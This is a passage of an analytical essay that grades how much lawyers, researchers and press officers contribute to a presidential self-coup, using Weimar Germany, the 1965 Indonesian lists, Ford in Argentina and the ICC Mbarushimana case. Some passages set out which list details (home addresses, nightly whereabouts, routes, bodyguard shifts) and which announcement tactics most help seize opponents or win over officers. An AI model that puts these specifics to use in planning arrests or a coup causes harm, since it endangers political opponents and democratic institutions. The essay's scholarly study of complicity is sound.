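### The signature as a separate choice

The lawyer who drafts the decree has a good argument for a low grade. Lawyers draft contracts that nobody signs and wills that clients tear up, and governments keep emergency decrees on file for disasters that never come. The president can refuse to sign, has better information than the lawyer, and holds the office that makes the text binding. On this view, the lawyer only drafted a document that the president used to carry out a coup.

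German history offers some support. In November 1932, the defence ministry ran an exercise to test whether it could enforce a military state of emergency. As part of the exercise, officials drafted a decree, which no government ever issued. Raithel and Strenge suggest that the decree might have offered a last chance to keep Hitler out of power.

Other drafts went unused at first but took effect later. During a Berlin transport strike in the same month, officials prepared a decree restricting the press and public meetings but did not issue it. Hitler's government issued most of it on 4 February 1933 and used it in the election campaign. Three weeks later, the cabinet approved harsher penalties for treason, copied almost word for word from a 1931 draft. The officials who wrote these texts could not have been sure who would use them, so their grades should be fairly low, even though a shelved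 draft remains available to the next government.

The stronger answer is that proximity already accounts for the president's choice. The earlier estimate gave the president a 0.9 chance of signing, which lowers the lawyer's score by a tenth. Lowering it further because the signature is a "separate choice" would count that choice twice. If the lawyer had good reason to put the chance at 0.1, and the later steps stayed equally likely, proximity would fall to about 0.07. The lawyer would deserve that low score, but few presidents order a dated decree closing the legislature when they are 90% sure they won't sign it.

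The decision to sign also partly depends on the drafting, because a finished text makes signing easier. Hindenburg could sign within a day of the fire because somebody had put a complete decree in front of him. Nor did Keitel's signature clear Lehmann, whose final draft made up most of what Keitel signed.

### Four requests for legal work

"Help with an emergency decree" can mean very different things. The entries below assume that nothing else about the request suggests a plot.

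| Request | How much a seizure would depend on it | What would still have to happen | How hard to undo |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Explain emergency law | Hardly at all, since the law is public | Almost everything | Nothing to undo |
| Draft a model statute with safeguards | Very little | A vote in the legislature, an emergency and someone willing to abuse the powers | Easy while the legislature can amend it |
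| Draft a decree for a declared flood | Not at all, if it covers only the flood | Someone would have to turn it to another purpose | Easy if it expires |
| Draft a decree closing the legislature without a legal basis | Heavily | A signature and obedience | Hard |

Explaining which rights a president may suspend, and who can overrule the president, helps students, journalists and opponents of a coup at least as much as plotters. The grade rises when the questions are about a particular plan. Someone who asks how to word a decree so that no court can review it before Friday is asking for help drafting it, even if a lawyer answers in ordinary prose.

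The German model decree of 1919 applied the protections of a 1916 law, under which a judge had to hear a prisoner no later than the day after the arrest and the prisoner could have a lawyer. But the government could leave these protections out whenever it issued a new decree. It did so for three months in 1923 and again in 1932, so many historians were wrong to believe that the 1933 decree was the first to omit them. Parliament never passed the law that was supposed to set the limits of emergency powers, partly because Hindenburg resisted it. A model statute with safeguards may therefore make a seizure of power harder, since a president can't remove a protection from a law by leaving it out of the next decree. If the client asks for the same text without the safeguards, the lawyer should find out why.

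A sensible decree for the flood might cover three provinces for thirty days and let officials close roads and requisition buses. Suppose the president's office then asks for one more clause, which postpones all sittings of the legislature until the emergency is over. The new clause should receive nearly the same grade as a decree written only to close the legislature, even though the flood is real and 95% of the text is unchanged. The flood doesn't require the postponement, because the legislature can meet somewhere else if its chamber is under water.

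An emergency decree with no legal basis is a clear warning, but a legal basis is little evidence that a decree is harmless. Germany's 1919 constitution allowed the president to suspend the seven articles named in the Reichstag Fire Decree of February 1933, though only temporarily. Raithel and Strenge date the open break with legality to a month later, when a new law applied the death penalty retroactively to the man who had set the fire. A lawyer who checked only whether the constitution allowed such decrees might have approved this one. It would have been more revealing to ask who could end it, and why a decree against Communist violence needed to let the national government take over the states.

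## Compiling the list of opposition officials

The decree gives the police a legal reason to make arrests, but they still need to know whom to arrest and where to find them. In the earlier estimates, the list scored lower than the decree on centrality (0.5 against 0.8) but higher on proximity (0.8 against 0.6) and irreversibility (0.8 against 0.5).

The list is less central partly because the president might rely on a media blackout instead of arrests. It is also useful even when incomplete. The decree is useless without the clause that suspends the legislature, but a list that omits ten of a hundred officials still allows ninety arrests. An omission matters only if it leaves someone important free, such as a speaker who could convene the legislature in another building.

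The list has higher proximity than the decree because fewer people have to agree before it is used. Ministers, generals and judges may all read the decree and object to it. The list goes to officers who already have orders to make arrests, and hardly anyone else reviews it.

Irreversibility is higher because nobody can recall copies of the list. If the coup collapses, the decree lapses, but anyone who kept a copy still has the list, and a militia or a later government can use it. A researcher who has second thoughts still knows the names, though, and can warn the people on the list.

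Whoever chooses the names on the list also chooses who will go to prison. If the president's aide gives a researcher forty names and asks for their current posts, the aide has chosen the victims. If the aide asks for "anyone who could make trouble", the researcher chooses them. Choosing the victims is part of the planning, so on Lepora and Goodin's account the researcher contributes more in the second case, even if the two lists turn out to be identical.

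### The US embassy's lists in Indonesia

On 1 October 1965, a group of Indonesian officers kidnapped and killed six army generals. The army, under General Suharto, blamed the Indonesian Communist Party (PKI), which had about three million members, and set out to destroy it. According to the National Security Archive's *Newly Declassified U.S. Embassy Jakarta Files Detail Army Killings* (2017), the army and its allies killed up to 500,000 alleged PKI supporters by March 1966 and imprisoned up to a million more. Suharto eventually ousted President Sukarno and ruled for 32 years.

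Robert Martens, a political officer at the US embassy in Jakarta, had been studying the party since 1963. The American journalist Kathy Kadane interviewed the former officials involved and reported in *Ex-agents say CIA compiled death lists for Indonesians* (1990) that Martens led a group of State Department and CIA officers who spent two years compiling lists of the party's leaders. They told her that the army received as many as 5,000 names, from national leaders down to village cadres. Martens handed over the names in batches over several months to an aide of Adam Malik, a minister allied with Suharto. The aide confirmed this and said that Malik passed them to Suharto's headquarters.

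Martens told Kadane that the lists were "a big help to the army" and that he probably had a lot of blood on his hands. But in a 1991 interview published by ADST, which collects American diplomats' oral histories, he said he had given the aide some basic material from the communist press about how the party was organised. He called it "certainly not a death list" and said he didn't know whether it had any effect. ADST adds that a New York Times reporter, Michael Wines, disputed Kadane's article after examining transcripts of her interviews. The CIA also denied any part in preparing or distributing the lists.

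Declassified files have settled some of this. The National Security Archive's *CIA Stalling State Department Histories* (2001), which published a volume of official documents that the CIA was holding back, describes a report that the ambassador, Marshall Green, sent to Washington on 10 August 1966. Green wrote that Indonesian security authorities were apparently using an embassy list of communist leaders, with the embassy's name removed, and that they seemed to lack "even the simplest overt information" about the party's leadership.

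IPT 1965, an unofficial people's tribunal that examined the killings, quotes more of the report. According to that passage, the Indonesian government received the list in December 1965, and its officials also asked for and received lists of officials in other organisations, including Baperki, an association of Chinese Indonesians. The embassy therefore did supply lists, and the security forces seem to have used at least one. The passage gives no number, so the figure of 5,000 still rests on Kadane's interviews.

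The evidence about what the embassy knew is stronger. Kadane cites cables from early October, before Martens handed over any names, which show that officials knew of the roundups and had unconfirmed reports of firing squads. In a 1997 letter to the *New York Review of Books*, she added that embassy officials regularly met Suharto's intelligence staff during the handover to learn who had been arrested or killed, and ticked those people off the embassy's own copies of the lists. Each batch of names was a separate task, and whatever Martens expected when he handed over the first, the embassy knew much more by the later ones.

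### What the army already had

The former officials disagreed about how much the army needed the names. Green told Kadane that the embassy had far more information about the party than the Indonesians did. Edward Masters, who supervised Martens, believed that the army had its own, less comprehensive lists. According to Kadane's 1997 letter, a former official who had dealt with Indonesian army intelligence said that its files covered the party's national officials but missed thousands of regional and local ones. Martens thought that Indonesians collectively probably knew more than he did, but that his information was organised.

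The centrality of a list depends on what the planners already have. The 0.5 for the researcher's list assumed that the police had nothing they could use instead. Suppose there is a 0.6 chance that police files would be good enough for the arrests. The plan then needs the researcher's list in only 40% of cases on that route, and the list's centrality falls to 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.2. If the chance were 0.1, the centrality would be 0.45.

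The score is lower if the police already hold files on the officials, because the list then adds less. It stays the same if other researchers would have compiled the list, just as the score for drafting the decree stays the same if other lawyers would have drafted it. Martens could fairly have argued that the army already had the names, but arguing that another embassy would have supplied them would have been a much weaker defence.

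Martens said, however, that the army lacked a good list because Indonesians under Sukarno had been too frightened to collect information on the party. Anyone who did so would have looked like an enemy of the state. Green gave a similar explanation. If they were right, the army could not easily have produced the lists itself, and Martens's work was more central than his account of "newspaper material" suggests. He also said he learned from talking with the aide that the aide, and perhaps the army, had no well-organised data, so he could foresee that the names would be useful.

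The lists were much less central to the killings as a whole. Even if all 5,000 people on them died, they would make up only about 1% of an estimated 500,000 dead. *Down to the Very Roots* (Robinson, 2017) argues that mass killing on this scale depended on the army's leadership, weapons and trucks. The army in Aceh began killing almost immediately, while Martens recalled that Malik's aide first came to him two to four weeks after the generals' deaths. The army also had other sources of names. The embassy files released in 2017 describe a list of 200 Baperki members that reached the army in the town of Kudus and read like a "Who's Who" of local business. Many of those listed "disappeared".

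The list can be more central to a smaller wrong, such as the arrest of a particular district secretary. If the army had never heard of this person and found the name on an American list, the list was probably essential to the arrest. The names of the party's most famous leaders added almost nothing, since everybody knew them. Some entries on a list can therefore deserve a high score and others a score close to zero.

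Robinson also shows that a person's fate could still depend heavily on the commander after the army had their name. West Java had enough loyal troops to carry out mass killings, but its commander preferred mass arrests, and relatively few people died there. In Bali, the killings did not begin in earnest for two months, until the military commander and the governor had been sidelined. In both places, few steps separated a list of communists from arrests, but how close the list was to killings depended on who was in command.

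The people's tribunal called the lists the clearest evidence of US complicity, because there was a strong presumption that the army would use them for executions. It thought the small arms and radios that the United States supplied were unlikely to have made any significant difference. Ranking the lists above the arms and radios is reasonable for knowledge and proximity, because an army that is executing communists would obviously use a list of communists to find people to execute. The ranking doesn't establish that the lists changed the outcome. The tribunal didn't need to show that they had, because it asked whether the help was material and whether those who gave it knew what it was for.

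### Ford's managers in Argentina

Argentina's armed forces seized power in March 1976. Two former managers of Ford's local company were tried for help they gave after the coup, so their contribution should be measured against the abduction of their workers rather than the coup. The Associated Press (2018) reported that a court in Buenos Aires convicted Pedro Müller, the factory's manufacturing director, and Héctor Francisco Sibilla, its security manager, on 11 December 2018. They had helped the dictatorship's agents round up 24 union workers, who were tortured and held in military jails. The court found that the two men chose targets and gave the agents information for the workers' kidnapping and torture.

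Besides providing the information, the managers allowed the military to set up a detention centre in the factory's recreation area, where interrogators beat handcuffed workers, according to the court papers quoted by DW. The court found that Sibilla was present during at least one torture session. It classed both men as "necessary participants" in the workers' illegal detention. Argentine law uses this term for people without whose help the crime could not have been committed.

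The court sentenced Müller to ten years and Sibilla to twelve, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Argentina* (2018). It gave fifteen years to Santiago Riveros, the former general in charge of the secret detention centre where the military held the men. Müller and Sibilla were under house arrest at the time, and *Argentina jails ex-Ford directors for 'dirty war' collaboration* reports that they would go to prison only after exhausting their appeals.

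"Necessary participant" resembles Lepora and Goodin's "definitely essential" if the wrong is the abduction of these 24 people. But the managers were not essential to the dictatorship, which could have ruled Argentina without Ford's help. The court also judged the information together with the detention centre, so its verdict doesn't show what grade the information alone would have received.

Still, an employer can usually supply information that Martens could not find in a newspaper, such as which workers organise the others and where each of them will be at a given time. The military detained Pedro Troiani and Carlos Propato, two of the union leaders, inside the factory. Their families then received letters claiming that the men had lost their jobs for not turning up to work.

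The person who compiles the list may not be the one who decides to hand it over. In a large company, a clerk might copy the personnel files because a manager asks for them, and never learn that the manager has promised them to the army. Villalba López (2022), in *Responsabilidad penal del directivo empresarial por complicidad*, uses the Ford judgments to examine why national courts find it difficult to hold officers of multinational companies liable as accomplices. For grading, the clerk's copying and the manager's handover are separate tasks. The copying may be just as central to the arrests that follow, even though only the manager knew where the files were going.

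### Four kinds of list

The request "compile a list of opposition officials" could produce any of the lists below.

| List | What it usually holds | Who needs it | How much an arrest would depend on it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public directory of legislators | Names, parties, districts, office contacts | Voters, lobbyists, other officials | Hardly at all, since the police can already use it |
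| Journalist's database | Votes, donors, business interests | Reporters and their readers | Little, unless it includes private contacts |
| Sanctions list | Names, aliases, dates of birth, passport numbers | Banks and border officials | Somewhat, because it separates people who share a name |
| List with home addresses, relatives and daily movements | Where people live, whom they live with, when they go out | Mostly people who want to reach them in person | Heavily |

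The extra details in the last list make it much easier to find people. The earlier proximity estimate, 0.9 × 0.9, holds only if the police can find everyone. If they have only names and can find half of the officials on the first night, each official's chance of arrest is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.5, or about 0.4. If addresses and daily routines let them find nine in ten, the chance is about 0.73.

To judge a field, the researcher can imagine deleting it and ask whether the list would still serve its stated purpose. A bank checking a sanctions list needs dates of birth, because without them it may freeze the account of a stranger with the same name. A lobbyist who wants to arrange meetings doesn't need them, so including them in a lobbyist's list can be a reason for questions.

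Home addresses have some legitimate uses. A reporter may want to check whether a legislator lives in the district, and a lawyer may need to deliver court papers. Both usually need only one or a few addresses. A request for the home address of every opposition legislator, and of nobody in the governing party, is much harder to explain. Information about relatives also has some legitimate uses. A journalist investigating a contract should find out whether the minister's husband owns the company that won it, but doesn't need to know which bus their daughter takes.

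Some fields have almost no use except to seize people, frighten them or protect them:

- where someone will sleep on a given night
- the route they take home, and when they take it
- when their bodyguard goes off duty
- which relatives might hide them

Plotters in Brazil gathered this kind of information when they tracked a Supreme Court judge. A protection team also needs it, but can get it from the people it protects. If the aide says the list is for the officials' safety, the researcher can ask their offices for the details, and an honest aide should not object.

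Information about officials' movements also goes out of date faster than anything else on the list. In his ADST interview, Martens described going out in the early hours to warn an anti-communist friend of a plot to kill him. The friend had already been warned and had gone to stay with his brother-in-law, a general, so anyone who went to his home address would have missed him, though a list of his relatives might have led them to the right house.

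### Whether public facts add anything

A researcher who used only public sources may say that the planners could have found everything on the list themselves. Martens, who took his names from the party's own press, made a similar argument. He compared his work to keeping records on the Nazi Party in the late 1930s so that Americans could tell its leaders apart.

The objection is right about some lists. Sending the president's office a link to the legislature's website adds almost nothing, and copying that page into a spreadsheet adds little more, because the planners already had the names in a usable form.

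Compiling public facts usually does help planners, because a fact can be public without the planners having it. Green's report is good evidence of this, since he thought the security authorities lacked "overt" information, the kind that anyone could have collected. Martens said the party had announced its new Central Committee in its newspaper a year or two before the killings began, but he doubted that anyone had kept the announcement to hand. He had spent two years piecing together the party's structure from its publications, and the army could use the result within weeks.

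If it takes half an hour to find and check each official's details, a list of 200 officials takes 100 hours. Planners who must act tomorrow night don't have that long, and asking around for help may alert the people they want to arrest. The researcher saves them the time and the risk, even though every entry came from a public source.

Compilers also correct mistakes. Suppose three men in one town share a name, and only one of them organises protests. A researcher who works out which one it is makes his arrest more likely and spares the other two. This could be a defence, but only if the police arrest the people on the list instead of a larger group. The people's tribunal quotes a CIA report from November 1965 that 300 peasant farmers were killed in Kediri, reportedly by mistake, and a more accurate list might sometimes save people like them. An army that is already killing people far beyond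 any list, however, will probably treat the new names as additional targets.

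## Formatting the press release

To format the coup's press release, the press officer puts a finished text under the president's letterhead, adds a date and a contact number, and sends it back. The earlier estimate gave this work a centrality of 0, on the assumption that the layout gave the planners nothing they needed. That assumption should be checked, because announcements seem to have decided some coups.

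### Why an announcement can decide a coup

The political scientist Naunihal Singh argues in *Seizing Power* (2014) that a coup is a coordination problem, rather than a battle won by the stronger side or an election won by the more popular side, as people often think. Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first* explains that each officer wants to do what the other officers are doing, so each has to guess what the others will do. The side that everyone expects to win therefore tends to win.

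Suppose a colonel prefers the lawful government. With made-up figures, he values being on the government's side at 10 if it wins, being on the plotters' side at 8 if they win, and being on the losing side at 0. If he thinks the plotters' chance of winning is p, joining them is worth 8p and staying loyal is worth 10(1 − p), so he joins once p is above 10/18, or about 56%. An announcement that raises his estimate from 40% to 60% makes him change sides, even though his politics and the number of soldiers behind the plot haven't changed. His soldiers then add to the plotters' forces, which gives the next colonel a better reason to join.

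A private message would be less effective, because the colonel also needs to know what the other colonels have heard. Singh made this point in an interview for On the Media's *Breaking News Consumers Handbook Military Coup Edition*, after the failed coup in Turkey in July 2016. He said that Twitter spreads information well but privately, whereas a national broadcast creates common knowledge.

Plotters have always tried to capture the radio station. In *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*, the historian Orbach (2017) writes that Singh's original contribution is his claim about what they should say once they have it. Singh argues that explaining why their cause is just wastes time, and that they should say they have already won and have the important commanders with them. Even if this is false, it can come true if enough officers believe it.

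Who makes the announcement also matters. The Turkish plotters had a newscaster read an anonymous statement, which Singh thought lacked credibility. A general who shows his face takes a risk, so viewers infer that he expects to win. During the Spanish coup attempt of 1981, King Juan Carlos went on television in his military uniform to oppose it. Singh credits that broadcast with defeating the coup.

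### How strong the evidence is

Singh compiled a dataset of 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000, about half of which failed. He also drew on 300 hours of interviews with participants and studied in detail seven cases in Ghana and the Soviet coup attempt of August 1991. Most of the Ghanaian officers told him their political beliefs had little to do with which side they took. They considered their own interests and their responsibility for their soldiers, and both gave them reason to join the likely winner.

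In the Soviet case, probably the most striking, the plotters had the senior officers' support and far more force than Boris Yeltsin's supporters. But Yeltsin's side persuaded the army and the public that the plotters were weak and that their troops were deserting. The plotters came to doubt that soldiers would obey them and called off their attack on the parliament.

The statistics support the theory less directly. Singh found that coups led by senior officers succeed more often, and he attributes this to their greater ability to control what others believe. But senior officers also tend to command more troops, so the battle theory could explain some of the pattern.

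Reviewers have generally admired the research. Sutton, a strategic analyst, said the data were of a uniformly high standard. Orbach accepts much of the theory but objects that seven of the eight detailed cases come from one country, and that starting in 1950 leaves out important earlier coups. He also thinks Singh underrates ideology. In July 1944, the officers who tried to kill Hitler kept assuring colleagues that the whole army was with them. Few believed them once it was clear that Hitler had survived, because everyone assumed that German soldiers would not turn against him while he lived.

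In The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, Beth Rabinowitz points out that several coups, including one in Turkey, failed although the plotters held the national broadcaster. She also suggests that access to the airwaves may partly be an effect of support the plotters already have. The failed coups show that a broadcast is not enough for success, but they don't lower its centrality, because a coup may still need one. Her point about existing support is a stronger objection to a high centrality score, since officers who already support a coup may not need an announcement to bring them in.

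Changes in the media weaken the case further. Edward Luttwak wrote in the preface to the 2016 edition of his handbook, *Coup d'État*, that plotters could no longer expect to gain much by seizing "the radio station", partly because even very small countries might have a dozen. In Turkey, President Erdoğan reached the nation through a phone and a television channel that the plotters had not yet shut down. Orbach concludes that both sides in a modern coup must compete to be believed without being able to silence each other.

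A president carrying out a self-coup has advantages most plotters lack, including a known face, a lawful title and usually a state broadcaster. Officers are used to obeying the president, so the announcement mainly has to keep them from wondering whether everyone else has stopped obeying. It still seems reasonable to give the announcement a centrality of 1, though not everyone who works on it necessarily gets that score.

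### Grading the work on an announcement

The figures below are again made up, and they assume that the text is true about who issued it.

| Task | Centrality | Proximity | Irreversibility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Formatting a finished text | 0 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Translating it for foreign reporters | 0 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Translating it for a garrison | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Writing it | 0.6 | 0.65 | 0.3 |
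| Choosing the hour | 0.2 | 0.65 | 0.3 |
| Broadcasting it | 0.7 | 0.85 | 0.6 |

Writing gets 0.6 for centrality, assuming the president has a 40% chance of finding adequate words without help. Rabinowitz reports Singh's view that Hugo Chávez's coup attempt in Venezuela had wide support but failed because the plotters' message was garbled. Singh also notes that "the military has taken over" is often spin, because a coup usually sets one faction of the military against another. Changing "some units support the president" to "the armed forces support the president" gives a doubtful colonel a reason to give in.

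Broadcasting gets 0.7 because phone calls and online posts might have reached the officers in time anyway. In a country with one radio station and no internet, the score would be close to 1. The hour matters less if the planners' first choice would probably have worked.

The centrality of translating the announcement depends on who needs the translation. Suppose the coup by force alone, which had a probability of 0.2, needs a garrison whose soldiers don't speak the president's language. Translating the announcement for them then has a centrality of 0.2. A translation for foreign reporters scores 0 because they don't control the capital. It may still help the new regime win recognition later, and South Korean prosecutors made a statement to foreign media part of their case against former president Yoon.

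The proximity scores use the earlier estimates of a 0.85 chance that the president's office issues the text and a 0.85 chance that the public believes it. The scores for the writer and the person who proposes the hour also include a 0.9 chance that the president approves. The score for the technician who broadcasts the announcement uses only the chance that the public believes it.

A broadcast is the hardest of these to undo. The president's office can correct a text it hasn't released yet, but a commander who has publicly backed the president because of a broadcast can't easily withdraw that support. The score is only 0.6 because another broadcast may still reach those who are waiting, as the Spanish king's did.

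### The spokesman of an armed group

Courts have seldom had to decide how much a press release contributes to other people's crimes, but the International Criminal Court's *Decision on the confirmation of charges* (2011) considers the question at length. Callixte Mbarushimana was the executive secretary of the FDLR, a Rwandan armed group fighting in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo. He lived in Paris and in 2009 issued about 65 press releases, most of them answering accusations against the group. Prosecutors alleged that the group's leaders planned attacks on civilians to extract political concessions, and that his media campaign was part of the plan. They charged him with contributing "in any other way" to the crimes of a group acting with a common purpose.

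The judges had to decide whether there were substantial grounds to believe the charges, which would have sent the case to trial. They held that a contribution had to be at least "significant". Without some threshold, they reasoned, every landlord, grocer, secretary, janitor or taxpayer who knowingly did something that helped such a group could be guilty. They listed five factors to help decide whether a contribution was significant:

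- how long the person kept taking part after learning of the group's criminal purpose
- any efforts to prevent the crimes or get in the group's way
- whether the person created the plan or only carried it out
- the person's position in the group, or in relation to it
- "perhaps most importantly", the person's role in relation to the seriousness and scope of the crimes

Lepora and Goodin also give more weight to people who create the plan, and a person's role in the crimes is close to what they call centrality. None of the factors is about the type of work. Rank matters, but it can matter much less than what the person did. The judges cited an earlier tribunal's remark that a low-ranking guard who releases gas into a full gas chamber is more culpable than a supervising guard at the perimeter who shoots one escaping prisoner.

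They also held that help given after a crime can count only if the helper and the group agreed on it beforehand. This fits Lepora and Goodin's point about condoning a wrong in advance. A press officer who promises on Monday to deny Thursday's arrests may have helped bring them about, while one who first hears of them on Friday has not.

The judges voted two to one not to confirm the charges. The majority first found too little evidence that the group's leaders shared a criminal purpose, which the charge required. Although that was enough for the charge to fail, the majority also examined Mbarushimana's work.

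The majority held that even an explicit denial of crimes in the media campaign was neutral in itself, unless he knew it was false and made it to further the group's policy. The majority thought the evidence was too weak on both points, and witnesses contradicted each other about how much the political leaders learned of events in the field.

On the charge of encouraging the troops, it found that he had written the releases for the international community. Many former soldiers had never heard of him. The group's military commander, Sylvestre Mudacumura, received all the releases and decided which to pass on based on their likely effect on morale. One witness said the spokesman's words motivated soldiers, but explained that the soldiers believed the words came directly from the group's president, Ignace Murwanashyaka.

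Judge Sanji Monageng dissented. She reasoned that a commander who chose releases for their effect on morale must have believed they had one. She thought it did not matter whether soldiers knew who had written the releases, as long as they thought the leadership was behind the words. She also relied on a message the majority did not mention, in which Mudacumura warned that if the statements stopped, "they'll be shooting at us every day".

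Monageng's best evidence concerned the editing of a press release. After the group attacked Busurungi in May 2009, Murwanashyaka emailed Mbarushimana that its fighters had carried out the attack and that women had died along with enemy soldiers. He then drafted a release denying responsibility for any civilians who had been living among the soldiers. Monageng concluded from phone records that it was Mbarushimana who called him about the draft, warned that nothing in it should suggest that the group might have killed civilians, and offered to make the changes. The published release said that the other side had attacked and had used civilians as human shields.

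The defence cited the acquittal at Nuremberg of Hans Fritzsche, a Nazi propagandist. Monageng replied that the evidence had not shown that Fritzsche controlled the content of his statements or knew they were false, whereas in her view Mbarushimana did both. She applied the five factors and found his contribution significant, though she rejected the prosecution's description of him as the "linchpin" of the plan.

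The prosecutor appealed, arguing that any contribution should be enough. In the International Criminal Court's *Judgment on the appeal of the Prosecutor* (2012), the Appeals Chamber dismissed the appeal without settling this, because the charge would have failed anyway without a common criminal purpose. Judge Silvia Fernández de Gurmendi agreed with the result but wrote separately that a contribution need not be significant. She pointed out that supplying food or utilities to an armed group can be significant or even essential, so requiring a minimum size does not solve the problem of everyday services. She would look instead at the causal and normative links between the contribution and the crime.

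Most of the case depended on weak or disputed evidence about what the leaders intended, what Mbarushimana knew and what the soldiers heard. With better evidence, he could have gone to trial under the same test. The kind of task mattered mainly because the majority presumed that a denial was neutral until prosecutors proved otherwise. The majority did not hold that press work could never be a criminal contribution.

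The five factors would favor the press officer who formats one release, because this is a junior employee carrying out a single task in someone else's plan. Fernández de Gurmendi's approach explains the low grade better, because the layout would have almost no causal link to the arrests even if the press officer were the president's deputy. A threshold based on size could also excuse a small change that did great harm, such as a false name at the top of the page.

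### When formatting is no longer peripheral

Formatting no longer scores 0 if the layout tells readers something important that the text does not.

**False attribution to a lawful authority.** Suppose the president's aide asks for the announcement on the constitutional court's letterhead, although the court has decided nothing. The text may be identical, but readers now think the judges have approved the decree. The routes that use the decree have a combined probability of 0.8. If there is a one-in-four chance that the army will refuse to accept the decree without the court's approval, the letterhead has a centrality of 0.8 × 0.25, or 0.2. If the army is certain to insist on approval, the score is 0.8, the same as for drafting the decree. The FDLR witness's account, which linked the spokesman's influence to the leader's name, partly illustrates how this can work.

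**Forged official appearance.** A release can name the right ministry and still be a forgery, with a copied seal, an invented reference number or a signature that the minister never gave. A police captain who receives it at three in the morning can't easily find out whether the minister approved it, but can see that it looks like last month's orders. It may therefore convince a captain who would have questioned a plain sheet of paper. The forgery also makes the press officer's responsibility much clearer, since people rarely copy a minister's signature unknowingly. A designer is in a different position if the signature came from the minister's own office and there was no reason to doubt it, or if the release is a prop for a film about an invented country.

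Sending an announcement in time for the evening news is ordinary press work. But suppose the press officer formats it as an emergency alert saying that all the regional commanders have accepted the decree, and schedules it to reach every barracks at five in the morning, before the commanders can call one another. On Singh's account, each commander may obey because he believes the others already have. The press officer has then helped to broadcast the announcement as well as format it, and should get a grade closer to the broadcaster's. Choosing the hour adds more to the press officer's contribution than entering a time that the aide supplied.

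A press officer can often detect a false attribution without knowing anything else about the plan. If an aide says the constitutional court has approved the decree, the court's press office can confirm whether it has.

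## Combining the grades into a decision

The decree scores higher than the list on centrality but lower on proximity and irreversibility. Deciding which task is worse to help with requires combining the scores. Lepora and Goodin's formula combines them with how bad the wrong is, how responsible the helper is, and how far the helper shares the planners' purpose.

### The formula

*Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* gives the formula as:

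blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

The part before the plus sign is the blame for helping. To show why this part includes badness, *On Complicity and Compromise* describes a scientist who sells the same essential bomb component to two governments. One tests its bomb in the middle of the ocean, and the other uses its bomb against thousands of civilians. The scientist contributes equally to both bombs, but selling to the second government is worse.

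The part after the plus sign is the blame for sharing the wrongdoers' purpose. Lepora and Millum compare two men who take the same job at a chemical weapons factory. George needs to pay his bills and has no other offer, while Henry wants to make chemical warfare more effective. Henry is more to blame, even though they do the same work.

If responsibility is zero, the total is zero, so the bank teller at gunpoint gets no blame under the formula. Blame for the contribution remains even if shared purpose is zero. Hating the coup does not reduce a lawyer's blame for contributing to it, because Lepora and Goodin regard disapproval of wrongdoing as "the moral default".

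The formula still assigns blame for the shared purpose when badness or contribution is zero. This is strange, because if the plan isn't wrong, there is nothing to be complicit in, and on Lepora and Goodin's account someone who contributes nothing is not complicit. A grader should therefore use the formula only after establishing that the plan is wrong and that the helper at least might have contributed to it.

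The formula also needs scales. In *Does Purchasing Make Consumers Complicit in Global Labour Injustice?*, Lawford-Smith applies it to people who buy clothes made in sweatshops. She reports that Lepora and Goodin suggest scoring contribution from 0 to 100 as a weighted average of six factors: centrality, proximity, reversibility, temporality, planning role and responsiveness. For shared purpose, they offer only a "more or less" ordering. Lawford-Smith gives no weights, and the choice of weights can change which task ranks highest.

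### One figure for each task

The table combines the earlier scores for centrality, proximity and irreversibility in three ways, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Task | Centrality | Proximity | Irreversibility | Average | Average, centrality counted double | Product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drafting the decree | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.24 |
| Compiling the list | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.32 |
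| Formatting the release | 0 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0 |

The list ranks first when the grades are averaged equally or multiplied, but the decree ranks first if centrality counts double. The decree overtakes the list once centrality has more than about 45% of the weight, with the rest split equally between proximity and irreversibility. Someone trying to stop the seizure has good reason to give centrality more than that, because it measures what the planners would lose without the task. Irreversibility might get more weight from someone more concerned about the people on the list.

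Formatting ranks last on all three measures. It would rank above the decree only if proximity had more than about 86% of the weight, which would be hard to justify.

Neither averaging the grades nor multiplying them is quite right. The average gives formatting a score of 0.27, nearly all of it for proximity, although the planners could do without the formatting. The same problem arises with Lawford-Smith's shoppers. She finds that a single purchase is rarely if ever central to the abuse of workers, but is usually irreversible and very often repeated. Shoppers are therefore likely to get a high score for contribution, which seems too harsh when the abuse hardly depends on any one purchase.

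Multiplying the grades avoids this because formatting scores 0, but a decree that anyone could cancel immediately would also score 0, even if the coup could not start without it. An average is better, as long as centrality gets a large share of the weight.

The table leaves out three of the six factors: temporality, planning role and responsiveness. Temporality is the least clear. Lawford-Smith takes it to mean whether the act is part of a repeated pattern. Goodin and Lepora also mention how frequent the contribution was, but their book uses the term for help given after the wrong as well. Planning role and responsiveness can matter a great deal. Suppose all six factors have equal weight, and a lawyer writes one decree exactly as the president's staff dictate it. If the lawyer scores zero on the three omitted factors, the contribution is 1.9/6, or 0.32. A lawyer who helps design the plan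 and closes the gaps in it might score 1 for both planning and responsiveness, which would raise the contribution to 0.65.

### The enthusiastic formatter

Suppose responsibility and badness are both 1, so that blame is contribution plus shared purpose. A press officer who adds a letterhead and shares half of the planners' purpose scores 0.27 + 0.5, or 0.77. A lawyer who drafts the decree but shares none of their purpose scores 0.63. The formula therefore gives the press officer a higher blame score than the lawyer, even though the lawyer contributed more.

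If the same people did the same work for a scheme only a tenth as bad as a coup, the lawyer's score would drop to 0.06 but the press officer's only to 0.53, because the formula doesn't multiply shared purpose by badness. The press officer would then be almost as much to blame for helping with this much smaller wrong as the lawyer was for helping with a coup.

Lepora and Millum's earlier account avoids this second result. It treats assistance and shared intention as the two parts of complicity, and the badness of the wrong affects both. If we add the two parts and multiply the total by 0.1, the press officer scores 0.08 and the lawyer 0.06. The press officer still scores higher, but neither bears much blame.

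Whether the press officer should come first depends partly on the scale for shared purpose. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* lists the top of that scale only as "max". If the maximum is 1, sharing the planners' purpose completely adds as much blame as making the largest possible contribution to the worst possible wrong. If the maximum is 0.2, the half-committed press officer gets 0.1 for shared purpose and a total of 0.37, well below the lawyer.

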